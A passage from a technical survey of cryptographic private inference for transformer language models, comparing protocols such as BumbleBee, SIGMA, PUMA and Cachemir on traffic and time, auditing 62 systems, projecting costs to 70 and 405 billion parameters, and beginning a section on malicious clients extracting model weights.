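The matrices are also large, and ordinary software does not compute some of the products, such as those that hide which words the client looks up. In BumbleBee, these look-ups took 33 seconds of a three-minute run of GPT-2 on a 128-token text.

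A model that writes text then needs another pass for every token, and no pass can start until the previous one has finished.

### From Iron to BumbleBee

Iron, which Meng Hao and colleagues published in 2022, was the first two-party system designed around transformers. It computes matrix products with HE in the same way as Cheetah. Running BERT-base on 128 tokens took 76.5 GB of communication. A 768 by 768 product takes about 30 MB, so BERT-base's 72 weight matrices would account for about 4 GB at most. Most of the rest must come from the non-linear steps, for which Iron adapted existing OT protocols.

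CipherGPT followed in 2023, designed for models that generate text. The weights are the same in every pass, so the parties can prepare the multiplications for many tokens in one large batch. They use vector oblivious linear evaluation, a relative of silent OT that multiplies one party's number by a long list of the other's. Lu and colleagues point out that this helps only when one dimension of the matrix reaches about ten million, so it doesn't help with classifying a single text. They put CipherGPT's traffic at 14 GB for GPT-2 with 256 input tokens.

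BOLT, from Qi Pang and colleagues in 2024, replaced GELU with a polynomial of degree 4 between −2.7 and 2.7 and straight lines outside that range. About a million GELUs (2²⁰) then took 3.85 GB of traffic, roughly a quarter of what the general-purpose method used. But BOLT computes its matrix products modulo a prime and its other steps modulo a power of two, so the parties must convert their shares back and forth. It also uses OT for the multiplications inside the polynomials and uses the older IKNP extension. The total traffic for BERT-base was 59.6 GB.

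BumbleBee needed 6.4 GB for the same task. Several changes contributed:

- It works modulo a power of two throughout, which removes BOLT's conversions between the two number systems.
- It packs the useful coefficients from many HE results into one ciphertext.
- It multiplies shares with HE even inside the activation functions, which takes five or six times less traffic than OT.
- It computes some functions with 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones.
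- It uses silent OT for comparisons and selections.

Lu and colleagues also build their polynomials from squares where they can. If a shared number is a + b, with one party holding a and the other holding b, its square is a² + 2ab + b², and only the product ab combines both parties' secrets. Multiplying two different shared numbers involves two such products, so squaring takes half the work.

Their separate measurements of each function suggest that GELU and softmax account for more than half of the 53 GB difference between BOLT and BumbleBee. At the measured rates, BERT-base's GELUs would take about 17 GB with BOLT's method and 1.8 GB with BumbleBee's, and its softmaxes would take about 17 GB and 3.7 GB.

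BumbleBee's approximations reduced accuracy only slightly. On three language tasks with BERT-base, one score stayed the same, one fell from 0.903 to 0.902, and one fell from 0.616 to 0.608.

### One token from LLaMA-7B

The same system ran LLaMA-7B on an eight-token prompt and generated one token. Each party used a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and 256 GB of memory, and the connection between them carried one gigabit per second. The run took 7.96 minutes and transferred 6.27 GB of data, including all preparation except loading the model from disk.

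| Operation | Time (seconds) | Traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Word look-up | 10.8 | 0.08 |
| Linear projections (products with weight matrices) | 316.3 | 1.20 |
| Products within attention | 11.8 | 0.78 |
| SiLU, LLaMA's smooth alternative to GELU | 17.3 | 2.13 |
| Multiplications in normalisation and softmax | 16.6 | 1.88 |
| Exponentials and divisions in softmax | 9.0 | 0.18 |
| Comparisons, selections and square roots | 3.3 | 0.01 |

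(The times in the table add up to 385 seconds, about a minute and a half less than the total.)

LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each, plus a final matrix that scores the vocabulary. Multiplying by these 225 matrices accounted for two-thirds of the total time but less than a fifth of the traffic. Lu and colleagues attribute about half of the traffic to the activation functions.

A one-gigabit connection can carry 6.27 GB in under a minute, so the processors spent most of the eight minutes on homomorphic encryption. If the parties had used OT for the linear projections, they would have exchanged about 13 TB, based on the formula for a single matrix product. Sending that much data would have taken more than a day over the same connection.

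GPT-2, with about a sixtieth of the weights, took 3.06 minutes and used slightly more traffic, 6.61 GB, because its prompt had 128 tokens. Under this kind of protocol, computation depends heavily on the number of weights, while traffic depends more on how many intermediate values the network produces, so a large model with a short prompt can need less traffic than a small model with a long one.

Eight tokens make a short sentence. If every token took as long as the first, a 300-token answer would take about 40 hours.

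### Adding a server or a dealer

The three-server system PUMA, which Ye Dong and colleagues released in 2023, needs neither OT nor HE. The title of their paper gives a time of five minutes for LLaMA-7B. In Lu and colleagues' tests on a one-gigabit connection, PUMA took 2.2 minutes for BERT-base and 4.0 minutes for the 24-layer BERT-large, while BumbleBee took 2.6 and 6.2 minutes. For BERT-base, PUMA sent 10.8 GB of data and BumbleBee sent 6.4 GB.

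Lu and colleagues write that BumbleBee can be faster than PUMA on a slower network of 400 megabits per second. In their measurements, BumbleBee was faster for GPT-2 (2.05 minutes against 2.42), but PUMA was slightly faster for both BERT models. A third server that is assumed not to collude therefore saves some time, but by 2025 the saving was modest.

The dealer in SIGMA, a system from Kanav Gupta and colleagues, supplies random data for a technique called function secret sharing. Suppose the parties hold shares of a secret number from 0 to 3 and want shares of a bit that is 1 if the number is at least 2. The dealer picks a random offset, say 1, and shifts the list of four possible answers by it, turning 0, 0, 1, 1 into 1, 0, 0, 1. It gives each party a share of the offset and a random-looking share of the shifted list, such as 1, 1, 0, 0 for one party and 0, 1, 0, 1 for the other.

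If the secret is 2, the parties add the offset and reveal the masked sum, 3, which is all they exchange. Each then reads position 3 of its own table, counting from 0. They find 0 and 1, which XOR to 1, the correct answer.

A table for 64-bit numbers would be too long to use. Function secret sharing replaces it with a short key, from which each party can compute the one entry it needs. But a transformer makes millions of comparisons, and each needs a new key because reusing an offset would reveal the difference between two secrets. For BERT-large, SIGMA's dealer must send each party 45 GB of keys for one query. These keys make up 97% of the system's traffic, and Lu and colleagues estimate that sending them takes 12 minutes on a one-gigabit connection.

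Published timings for SIGMA depend on which phases they include. The SIGMA paper reports only the time for the phase after the keys have arrived, which is very fast. A service could deliver keys overnight and answer queries quickly in the morning, but it would still need storage and bandwidth for tens of gigabytes of keys per query.

*FuseFSS* (2026) reduces key size by 20% to 24% and key generation time by 14% to 23% compared with SIGMA. In FuseFSS, the client splits the input between two servers that must not collude. If the same size reduction applied to BERT-large, each server would still receive about 35 GB of keys per query.

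### Fusing layers

*Breaking the Layer Barrier* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that over 80% of BumbleBee's traffic came from rounding after multiplications and from converting between ciphertexts and secret shares, steps that have no counterpart in an ordinary transformer. These steps occur inside most of the operations in the LLaMA-7B table.

BLB combines operations across layer boundaries. The last two steps of LayerNorm, the weight-matrix multiplication that follows and the first three steps of an approximated GELU use only additions and multiplications. BLB computes them all together under homomorphic encryption (HE), so the parties convert and round once instead of after each step.

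Doing this with BumbleBee's type of HE would make the numbers too long. If a program stores 1.5 as 1,500, using a factor of 1,000, the square has a factor of a million, and squaring again gives a factor of a trillion. BLB instead uses CKKS, an HE scheme that can divide the factor back down after each multiplication without decrypting.

This required a safe way to turn CKKS ciphertexts into secret shares. Xu and colleagues showed that an earlier system, MP2ML, drew its masks from too narrow a range, which could leak part of the hidden result. Their replacement draws masks uniformly from the whole range.

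They also ran several systems on one machine with simulated networks. The table gives results for BERT-base with 128 tokens, alongside the earlier measurements by Lu and colleagues.

| System | Traffic (GB) | Minutes at 1 Gbps (Lu and colleagues) | Minutes at 1 Gbps (Xu and colleagues) | Minutes at 100 Mbps with 80 ms delay (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 76.5 | about 34 | 66.7 | – |
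| BOLT | 59.6 to 63.6 | 8.9 | 22.1 | 130.0 |
| SIGMA, with key delivery | 34.4 | about 4 | 7.8 | 48.6 |
| BumbleBee | 5.8 to 6.4 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 22.1 |
| BLB | 3.0 | – | 6.1 | 17.2 |

The two teams agree closely on traffic but not on time. BOLT and BumbleBee took two to two and a half times as long on the second team's machine as on the first's, at the same nominal network speed. Both teams say they copied Iron's time from the Iron paper, but one gives about 34 minutes and the other 66.7 minutes. Traffic is therefore a safer basis than time for comparing systems across papers.

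BLB halved BumbleBee's traffic, but on CPUs it was slower over the fast connection, because longer chains of multiplications make homomorphic encryption (HE) slower. With a GPU for the HE, BLB took 2.5 minutes and BumbleBee took 4.3.

Xu and colleagues report that BLB reduces traffic 21-fold compared with BOLT, but in that comparison BLB ran on silent OT and BOLT on IKNP. When both systems used the same kind of transfer, the reduction was about fourfold, so silent OT accounts for the remaining factor of roughly five. Improvements in oblivious transfer have evidently mattered at least as much as the rearrangement of layers.

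*Nimbus* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work per query by having the owner encrypt the weights and send them to the client once, during setup. The client stores them on disk, multiplies its share of each input by the encrypted weights, and returns masked results for the owner to decrypt. The client therefore doesn't have to send its inputs as ciphertexts. *Nimbus* also approximates GELU and softmax with polynomials that fit most closely where real inputs tend to fall. This allows simpler polynomials, with an average accuracy loss of 0.08%.

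For BERT-base, Nimbus was at least 2.7 times as fast as BumbleBee and used 60% less traffic. The maximum speed-up is 4.7 times in the Nimbus paper's abstract but 5.9 times in its introduction. The traffic for each query excludes the one-time delivery of the weights.

A model owner might hesitate to give every client an encrypted copy, because the copy stays secret only as long as nobody breaks the encryption. The client also needs a powerful computer. Li and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that existing systems are already designed for clients with something like 64 processor cores and 128 GB of memory.

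### Keeping the cache encrypted

BERT classifies a text in one pass, so tests on BERT provide little evidence about text generation, which takes one pass per token. Without a private version of the KV cache, the parties have to process the whole text again in each pass.

A second problem is that generating one token at a time wastes ciphertext space. A 128-token prompt fills many ciphertexts, but a single new token in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, which would occupy less than a tenth of a ciphertext with 8,192 places. Ordinary servers keep their processors busy by handling many clients' requests together, but Xu and colleagues point out that data from different clients cannot share a ciphertext because each client has its own key.

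In *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse*, Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues (2026) address both problems with a system called CryptoGen. The server keeps the cache encrypted under the client's key and adds each new token's keys and values to unused places in existing ciphertexts. The errors inside HE ciphertexts grow with use, so the server occasionally adds a random mask to part of the cache and sends the masked part to the client. The client decrypts it, re-encrypts it and sends it back, and the server removes the mask.

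Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on a single 16-core workstation and compared CryptoGen with a version of BOLT that they had adapted for generation. These are the times for one of the model's 12 layers:

| Length of text (tokens) | BOLT (seconds) | CryptoGen (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| 128 | 28.4 | 16.5 |
| 256 | 81.1 | 33.8 |
| 512 | 225.7 | 65.6 |

CryptoGen's advantage over BOLT grows with the length of the text, as one would expect from a cache. According to the abstract, CryptoGen is 4.4 to 7.6 times as fast per token for lengths from 128 to 512, but the times in the table give a speedup of only 1.7 to 3.4 times. BOLT is also a weak baseline here, since its designers did not build it for text generation.

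At 512 tokens, CryptoGen would take about 13 minutes per new token to run all 12 layers of a model with little more than a hundred million weights. Products between the new token and the encrypted cache make up 86% of that time. The corresponding products were a small part of the total in BumbleBee's LLaMA-7B run, which had only eight tokens to attend to, so the bottleneck may differ between long and short conversations.

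### Hiding choices that depend on the text

Ordinary language models save work by skipping computations that a particular input does not need. This is a problem for private inference because which computations a model skips can reveal something about the input.

Many large models use a mixture of experts. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one or a few of them. In a typical hybrid protocol, the owner multiplies the client's encrypted data by unencrypted weights. If the owner knows which expert's weights to use for a token, it learns something about that token. Running every expert and discarding the unwanted results would hide the choice, but would lose the computation saved by running only a few.

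*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) encrypts the router's choice of expert. Suppose there are three experts, whose weights in some position are 4, 9 and 2, and the router picks the second. The parties produce an encrypted list containing 0, 1 and 0. The owner multiplies each weight by the matching entry and adds the results, 0 × 4 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 2, to get an encryption of 9 without knowing which expert it came from. The owner repeats this for every position to get one encrypted expert, and runs only that one. The owner still has to go through all the experts' weights, but the parties compute the activation functions only once. However, the owner must now multiply encrypted inputs by encrypted weights, which is slower than using unencrypted weights.

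The largest test ran Switch-Base, a model with 128 experts per expert layer and 7 billion weights, on eight tokens. Over a one-gigabit connection, SecMoE took 12.1 minutes and 2.9 GB, including preparation. BumbleBee, which ran all the experts, took 32.3 minutes and 19.1 GB. Shen and colleagues could not test 256 experts because 128 GB of memory per machine was not enough.

In this test, SecMoE did much less computation per token than the LLaMA-7B experiment. The router picked only one expert for each token, so the computation resembles that of a model with about 0.2 billion weights, not 7 billion. Choosing several experts would require more encrypted products. Some of the other reported timings look unreliable. For example, the times for Switch-Base with 32 experts on the slower network are identical to those for a much smaller model.

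Models can also discard tokens partway through, because many words contribute little to a classification. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *SecDTD* that models usually do this after softmax, which is too late for private inference because softmax and the steps before it take up much of the running time. SecDTD scores the tokens before softmax and removes the lower-scoring half. In one test it did this in three of BERT-base's 12 layers, which left 16 of 128 tokens.

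SecDTD drops low-scoring tokens without either party learning which ones. The parties find the median score with secure comparisons, then use an OT-based swap to move the low-scoring tokens to the end of the list, where they can be cut off. Sorting 256 scores completely would take 4,608 comparisons, while SecDTD's search for the median took between 339 and 598 on average, depending on the task.

An earlier method, CipherPrune, instead dropped every token whose score fell below a fixed threshold. The number of remaining tokens then depends on the text, and both parties can see it because it determines how much data they process. The number is always the same for a given text, so Cai and colleagues compare it to a fingerprint. SecDTD always removes half the tokens, so the number reveals nothing. Its search for the median still varies in length, and Cai and colleagues rely on random choices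 during the search to keep the length from identifying a text.

SecDTD, which drops tokens that seem unimportant, made BERT-base up to 4.47 times as fast when added to BOLT and 4.19 times as fast when added to BumbleBee. With BumbleBee and 256 tokens, a classification took 117 seconds instead of 491 at three gigabits per second. At 100 megabits per second with a delay of 80 milliseconds, it took 23 minutes instead of 93. Accuracy on that task fell by about one percentage point. SecDTD was tested only on classification. Text generation may not tolerate losing seven-eighths of the tokens, because a detail that seemed unimportant when the prompt was first processed might matter later.

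### Doing without oblivious transfer

A system that uses HE for everything needs no OT and very little traffic, but until recently it needed far too much computation. NEXUS, an early example, sent only 0.2 GB for BERT-base, but Xu and colleagues report that it took 457 minutes on CPUs and 20 minutes on a GPU.

Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) designed *Cachemir*, an HE-only system for generating text. Most hybrid systems require the client to have a server-class machine, but *Cachemir* does not, because the server does all the computation. Yu and colleagues cite this requirement as a reason to avoid hybrid systems. They also object that hybrid systems depend on either heavy OT traffic or a third party that does not collude.

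Cachemir keeps an encrypted cache and fills the empty places in each ciphertext with copies of the new token's data. Llama-3-8B represents a token with 4,096 numbers, and each ciphertext has 32,768 places, enough for eight copies. The server multiplies the copies by different parts of a weight matrix at the same time.

Generating one new token takes 1.61 minutes on an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, with a 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens. This includes a share of the time for processing the prompt. On ordinary processors, it would take more than four hours. Bootstrapping, which refreshes the ciphertexts, takes 59% of the time on the graphics processor. The polynomial approximations did not change the model's text-prediction score to two decimal places.

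That is about five times as fast as BumbleBee's eight minutes per token, for a slightly larger model and a much longer text. The comparison is uneven because BumbleBee used no graphics processor, and Xu and colleagues have since shown that one helps hybrid systems too. Yu and colleagues also measured the parts of the model separately and added up the results, rather than timing a complete run. Once prepared for HE, the weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. The A100 has only 80 GB of memory, so a real service would have to spread the weights over several processors or load them repeatedly. The cache takes another 17 GB for every 1,024 tokens of each client's conversation.

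Even at 1.61 minutes per token, a 300-token answer would take about eight hours. Some systems, such as PermLLM (2024), have reported speeds of a few seconds per token, but they let one party see shuffled intermediate values.

Two 2026 papers continue the work on HE-only generation. *ROSETTA* combines CKKS with a second HE scheme, and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* concerns when to refresh the ciphertexts. Protection against parties who cheat has received less attention. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* cites one attempt for large language models, a 2026 system called SMASH that aims for malicious security.

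## Audits and cost projections for frontier-size models

Nobody has published results from running private inference on a fully protected dense model with 70 billion or more weights, so every figure for models of that size is extrapolated from smaller ones. Results for smaller models are hard to combine because each team chooses its own model, machines, network and assumptions about who might cheat. Das and colleagues audited 62 systems published between 2022 and July 2026 to determine which results can be compared and what they imply for larger models.

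### One comparable pair

For each system, an auditor filled in a card with the largest model tested, the data the protocol protects, the number of parties, how closely the private version follows the original model, and what the reported time includes. The auditor entered only what the paper states and marked the rest as unknown.

Das and colleagues then compared all 1,891 pairs of cards on eight points: the protected data, the parties and how they may behave, the type of model and task, fidelity to the original model, the phases included in the reported resource use, batching, the network, and whether the paper gives enough detail. Two results count as directly comparable only if they match on all eight.

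One pair matches on every point. Another 92 have no known conflict but are missing some information, and 1,798 conflict on at least one point. Many of these conflicts are unsurprising because some systems classify text and others write it. But of the 395 pairs whose systems do the same kind of job, 339 conflict on something else, usually the parties (208 pairs) or fidelity (118).

BOLT and BumbleBee nearly qualify. Both are two-party hybrids that ran BERT-base, and they match on six points. But the BOLT paper does not state whether its cost is averaged over several queries, and the BumbleBee paper counts message rounds only for individual steps.

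The exact count depends on how finely one divides the categories. Nearly all the systems assume semi-honest parties, yet 1,422 pairs conflict on the parties and their behaviour. That total is high apparently because the audit treats "two-party" and "client-server" systems as different, although the two parties are usually a client and a server.

The coding also involved judgement. Das and colleagues had a language model fill in the cards again without seeing the first set. Its entries matched the auditor's in 70% of cases overall, 63% for the party arrangement and 74% for fidelity, the two points that ruled out the most pairs. The researchers checked the disagreements against the papers and corrected 40 of 992 entries. Counting every unknown as a match would still leave 93 comparable pairs, or 5%.

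A team can avoid this problem by rerunning its rivals' code on its own machines, as Lu and colleagues did with BOLT and PUMA. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this more broadly in *Private Transformer-Based Model Inference*, where they tested whether earlier systems were reproducible, reran representative ones under standard settings, and wrote guidance on which trade-offs suit which deployment. Das and colleagues also conclude that the published evidence cannot support a single ranking.

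The only comparable pair is NEXUS and a newer HE system. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Euston*, using their own reimplementation of NEXUS. Even these two papers differ on whether the total should include the client's preparation time. A later paper, *Breaking Euston*, showed that the newer system's compact way of sending inputs lets the model owner recover them easily. The audit's eight points cover only the protection a paper claims, so a system can match another on all eight without providing that protection.

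### What made the faster systems faster

Das and colleagues also looked for the main reason behind each paper's reported improvement.

| Main reason | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better protocol | 22 |
| Different task, or a changed or approximated model | 17 |
| Several reasons, none dominant | 11 |
| Weaker or different security assumptions | 5 |
| Faster component, with no full system tested | 4 |
| Different hardware or network | 3 |

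Better protocols contributed to the speed-up in 49 of the 62 papers, but all 49 also differed from the baseline in other ways. For example, a new system might have a better way to compute GELU but also use a coarser approximation of it and a faster network. The reader then cannot tell how much of the speed-up comes from the cryptography.

The count of zero purely cryptographic speed-ups is partly a result of the rule. A speed-up qualifies only if the new system and its baseline match in every other respect, and a missing detail is enough to disqualify it. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 62 papers reports enough for a clean comparison of running times. The human and the language model also agreed on the main reason for the speed-up in only 37 papers. The finding is therefore good evidence that researchers rarely isolate the effect of a new protocol, but it reveals little about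 the size of that effect.

### Thirteen billion since 2024

In a list by Das and colleagues, the largest model under conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 (Iron) to 7 billion in 2023 (PUMA) and 13 billion in 2024 (SIGMA). It had grown no further by July 2026, while the largest public models had passed a trillion parameters. The list omits two bigger results: CryptoMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters that uses about 2.8 billion for each token, and FLUTE, which encrypts only part of a 70-billion-parameter model.

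The record of 13 billion parameters would be lower if it counted only two-party systems that report their full running time, because SIGMA relies on a dealer and its reported times leave out key delivery.

Das and colleagues attribute the plateau in model size to limits on setup data, bandwidth and batching, which their projections quantify. Other measures improved while the record size stayed the same. The time per token for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters fell from about 14 minutes in the first BumbleBee paper to under two minutes in Cachemir, and other teams worked on encrypting caches and hiding which experts a model selects. The gap in size between the record and frontier models also overstates the difference in computation, because many trillion-parameter models are mixtures of experts that use only some of their parameters for each token, which SecMoE and similar protocols can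 partly exploit.

### Projecting to 70 and 405 billion

To estimate the cost of larger models, Das and colleagues collected 256 measurements from 20 systems and assumed a power law:

cost ∝ P^β

Here P is the number of parameters and β determines how fast the cost grows with P. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much if β is 1, and about 3.2 times as much if β is 0.5. They treated each system separately to avoid mixing results from different machines or security assumptions.

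SIGMA reports tests of models from 0.124 to 13 billion parameters, which is enough to fit the scaling exponent β. For the size of the dealer's keys, β is 0.72. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters multiplies the parameter count by 5.4 and the key size by 5.4^0.72, or about 3.4, so the keys would grow from 419 GB to 1.4 TB.

Where a paper covers only one large model, Das and colleagues had no curve to fit, so they assumed the exponents. BumbleBee's projected time grows in proportion to P and its traffic in proportion to the square root of P.

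| System | Per token | 7 to 13 billion (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two parties and a dealer, without key delivery | Time | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| | Traffic | 12–19 GB | 58 GB | 188 GB |
| | Dealer's keys | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA, three servers | Time | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| | Traffic | 2.1 GB | 21 GB | 119 GB |
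| BumbleBee, two-party hybrid of HE and OT | Time | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| | Traffic | 5.6 GB | 18 GB | 43 GB |
| NEXUS, HE only, average over 32 queries | Time | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS, one query at a time | Time | 28 min (calculated) | 4 h | 23 h |

A 70-billion-parameter model running on ordinary software takes tens of milliseconds per token on one GPU server. Das and colleagues estimate that the private versions take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long.

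Of these systems, only BumbleBee uses oblivious transfer and needs no third party. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it would take 2.3 hours per token and send 18 GB between the two machines. A 200-token answer, about a long paragraph, would therefore take 460 hours, or about 19 days, and require 3.6 TB of communication. With 405 billion parameters, the same answer would take more than 100 days and require 8.6 TB. These figures are projections, and no one has attempted such a run.

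### How sound is the projection?

Das and colleagues tested the power law by fitting it to SIGMA's three smaller models and predicting the costs of the fourth, which has 13 billion parameters. The predictions were within 8% for time, 3% for traffic and 6% for key size. However, the largest model in the fit had 7 billion parameters, so the test extrapolated by less than a factor of two, while the projections go 5 and 31 times beyond the largest model measured. Costs could also jump where a larger model no longer fits in memory or needs larger ciphertexts, and Das and colleagues point out that no power law can predict such jumps.

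The same test was impossible for BumbleBee, which has only one measurement on a large model, now out of date. The figure of 832 seconds per token matches the 2023 version of the system, for which Lu and colleagues reported 13.87 minutes. Their 2025 version took 7.96 minutes for the same model and prompt length, with 64 processor cores per machine instead of 104. Most of the speedup came from multiplying by the weight matrices, which took 316 seconds instead of 747. The audit's traffic figure of 5.6 GB matches neither version (6.8 GB in 2023 and 6.3 GB in 2025).

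Applying the same rules to the 2025 measurements gives about 1.3 hours and 20 GB per token at 70 billion parameters. The 200-token answer would then take 11 days and 4 TB instead of 19 days and 3.6 TB. The private model would still be roughly 100,000 times slower than the ordinary one.

The assumed exponents matter about as much. Das and colleagues tried values of β from 0.8 to 1.2, which gives 12 to 31 days for the original BumbleBee figure. The square-root rule for traffic is probably too optimistic, because larger models have more layers as well as wider ones. The rule would be right if only the width grew, since doubling the width of a layer doubles the intermediate values and quadruples the weights. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80 layers with 8,192. The larger models therefore have five times as many intermediate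 values, while the square-root rule allows for only 3.2 times as many.

The original experiment used a prompt of only eight tokens, and a realistic prompt would need more computation. But BumbleBee ran on CPUs, and GPUs would speed it up. Even with GPUs, a private answer would take much longer than the few seconds chatbot users expect.

### Keys, bandwidth and batches

SIGMA has the shortest projected time, 115 seconds per token, but only because that figure excludes the time needed to deliver 1.4 TB of keys. Das and colleagues calculate that delivery would take about 20 minutes over a 9.4-gigabit connection. In their introduction, they describe such data as one-time setup, which is misleading because every query needs a new set.

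Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026), in *Beyond Latency*, ran several kinds of private inference on identical hardware and calculated the network time from the number and size of the messages. With a small image model on a slow long-distance connection, a dealer-based system handled about six images per second while it had stored keys, and 0.4 per second once it had to wait for new ones. Reading BERT-base's keys from a slow disk also reduced the system's throughput, to 12% of what it was with the keys in memory.

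Faster processors would not reduce the time needed to send the data. At 100 megabits per second, sending the projected 18 to 58 GB per token would take 24 to 77 minutes. On a one-gigabit connection, BumbleBee's 18 GB would take nearly two and a half minutes, so the 200-token answer would take eight hours even if computation were instantaneous.

Traffic also costs money. At $0.02 per gigabyte, the AWS rate that Huang and colleagues use for fast connections, the 3.6 TB for one answer would cost $72. They put a machine with one graphics processor at roughly $0.001 per second, and at that price renting two machines for 19 days would cost about $3,300. (BumbleBee ran on different machines, so this is only an indication.)

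The third limit that Das and colleagues name is dependence on batching. NEXUS reaches 7.6 minutes per token only as an average over 32 queries. They calculate that the whole batch takes about four hours and that a single query takes just as long. Batching would therefore suit a hospital with thousands of records to process better than a person waiting for a reply.

Protocols based on secret sharing also depend on batching, but for a different reason. They exchange many small messages, and queries in a batch can share the waiting time. Huang and colleagues found that processing 128 texts at once over a fast long-distance connection raised the throughput of one such system 51-fold on BERT-base.

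This waiting time is another obstacle for large models, and Das and colleagues' three limits do not include it. In Huang and colleagues' results, secret sharing took 5.2 seconds to run BERT-base on one text over a very fast local network, not counting preparation. Over a long-distance connection with the same bandwidth and a round trip of 70 milliseconds, it took 182 seconds. Nearly three minutes of that was waiting, for about 2,500 round trips across 12 layers. If an 80-layer model needed the same number of round trips per layer, it would spend about 20 minutes per token waiting. The dealer-based system needs fewer round trips but would still wait about three and a half minutes. Faster processors and higher bandwidth would not shorten these delays, which depend mainly on distance.

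### Which method wins depends on the network

Huang and colleagues' measurements also show why a ranking from one laboratory may not hold in another. These are their times for BERT-base with a 128-token text, including preparation:

| Connection | Secret sharing with a dealer's function keys (seconds) | Secret sharing with bit conversion (seconds) | HE only (seconds, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
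| Local, 1 GB per second | 24 | 9.1 | 149 |
| Long-distance, 1 GB per second | 55 | 187 | 149 |
| Long-distance, 70 MB per second | 301 | 243 | 149 |

Each method is fastest on one of the three connections, and only HE takes the same time on all of them.

Huang and colleagues regard long-distance connections as the realistic case, because servers in the same data centre are harder to trust not to collude. They did not test hybrids of homomorphic encryption and oblivious transfer, but expect them to fall between the other methods.

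### Faster processors and special chips

Hardware could change these projections, but more for some methods than others. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which GPUs sped up one of the main homomorphic encryption operations by up to 100 times. But multiplying by the weight matrices took two-thirds of the time in BumbleBee's 2025 run, so even eliminating that time would make the run only about three times as fast.

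A system that uses only homomorphic encryption (HE) has more to gain. Cachemir takes 1.61 minutes per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (2026) reports 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B on eight consumer GPUs, but it encrypts only the last 128 tokens of the prompt, so it suits a private question about a public document but not a long confidential file.

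If time grows in proportion to model size, as Das and colleagues assume for NEXUS, the first of these systems would need about 14 minutes per token at 70 billion parameters, and the second about 5.5 minutes. A 200-token answer would take about two days on the first and 18 hours on the second. These projections are rougher than the audit's, since each starts from a single measurement and assumes enough memory. They are still far below the four hours per token that the audit gives for a single NEXUS query, so a projection based on a system only a year or two old can be badly out of date.

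Memory may be a serious obstacle. Huang and colleagues estimate that the largest layer of BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights, needs 112 GB of graphics memory under the HE software they tested. Moving data in and out of the computer's main memory instead could make that layer 30 times slower. They also cite a study that ran BERT-base under HE on eight of NVIDIA's B200 processors and achieved lower throughput than their own dealer-based system did once its keys were in place.

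Several groups have designed chips specifically for homomorphic encryption. Huang and colleagues expect these chips to make it much faster, but knew of none on sale as of April 2026. To produce one token per second at 70 billion parameters, the eight-processor system would need to be about 330 times faster and have enough memory for the task.

Huang and colleagues also modelled what would happen if processors kept improving faster than networks, as they have in the past. Even if computing speed improved 100 times as much as bandwidth, HE would struggle to run as fast as the dealer-based system does after key delivery. If key delivery is included, the dealer-based system soon becomes the slowest of the three. The long-term trend therefore favours HE over methods that exchange a lot of data, including those based on OT.

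Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about HE in *Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*. All four are affiliated with the HE company Duality Technologies. They argue that 20 recent systems, covering models of up to 8 billion parameters, disprove earlier surveys' conclusion that HE could not handle the non-linear layers. They also find that good approximations keep accuracy high at that size.

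Al Badawi and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption makes inference roughly 10,000 times slower, which is within Das and colleagues' range, and call it impractical for many uses in which a person is waiting. Only a fifth of the systems they surveyed run a standard model unchanged with the whole prompt encrypted. Their own open-source system does, but it currently runs only BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini, two of the smallest transformers in use.

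These projections cover only the model. A commercial service may also use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a private collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Yaluhin (2026) surveyed methods for protecting both inference and retrieval in *Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and found no design that keeps everything from query to answer confidential.

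## Attack studies: clients who break the protocol

Most of the systems that Das and colleagues audited assume semi-honest parties, including SIGMA, PUMA, BumbleBee and NEXUS, the four behind the audit's cost projections. For a model owner, this is the assumption most likely to fail. Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out in their 2021 conference slides, *MUSE*, that a service has one server but many clients, who have different motives and can easily stay anonymous. The company that runs the server usually has a reputation to protect. Most of the research therefore considers a semi-honest owner and a malicious client.

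### A part in every layer

With an ordinary interface, the user chooses an input and receives an output. In a protocol based on secret sharing, the client also holds a share of every intermediate value and feeds that share into the next step. Even a small transformer computes millions of GELUs for a short text, and the client supplies part of the input to each one.

If the client changes its share before feeding it in, the secret value changes by the same amount. The owner cannot detect this because, to keep the query private, it never sees the client's share in readable form.

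This extra access matters because the non-linear layers make a network hard to copy. Without them, the network would be a system of linear equations, which a client could solve after collecting enough answers. A client that can alter the values between layers can avoid much of this difficulty.

### What the attacks recovered

In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues showed that a malicious client could extract a model's weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack on an ordinary interface (the slides give the lower figure as 24). The attack applies to protocols that keep intermediate values as additive shares, including MiniONN, Gazelle, Delphi and CrypTFlow2. It recovers the weights exactly, and the number of queries depends on the number of weights, not the number of layers.

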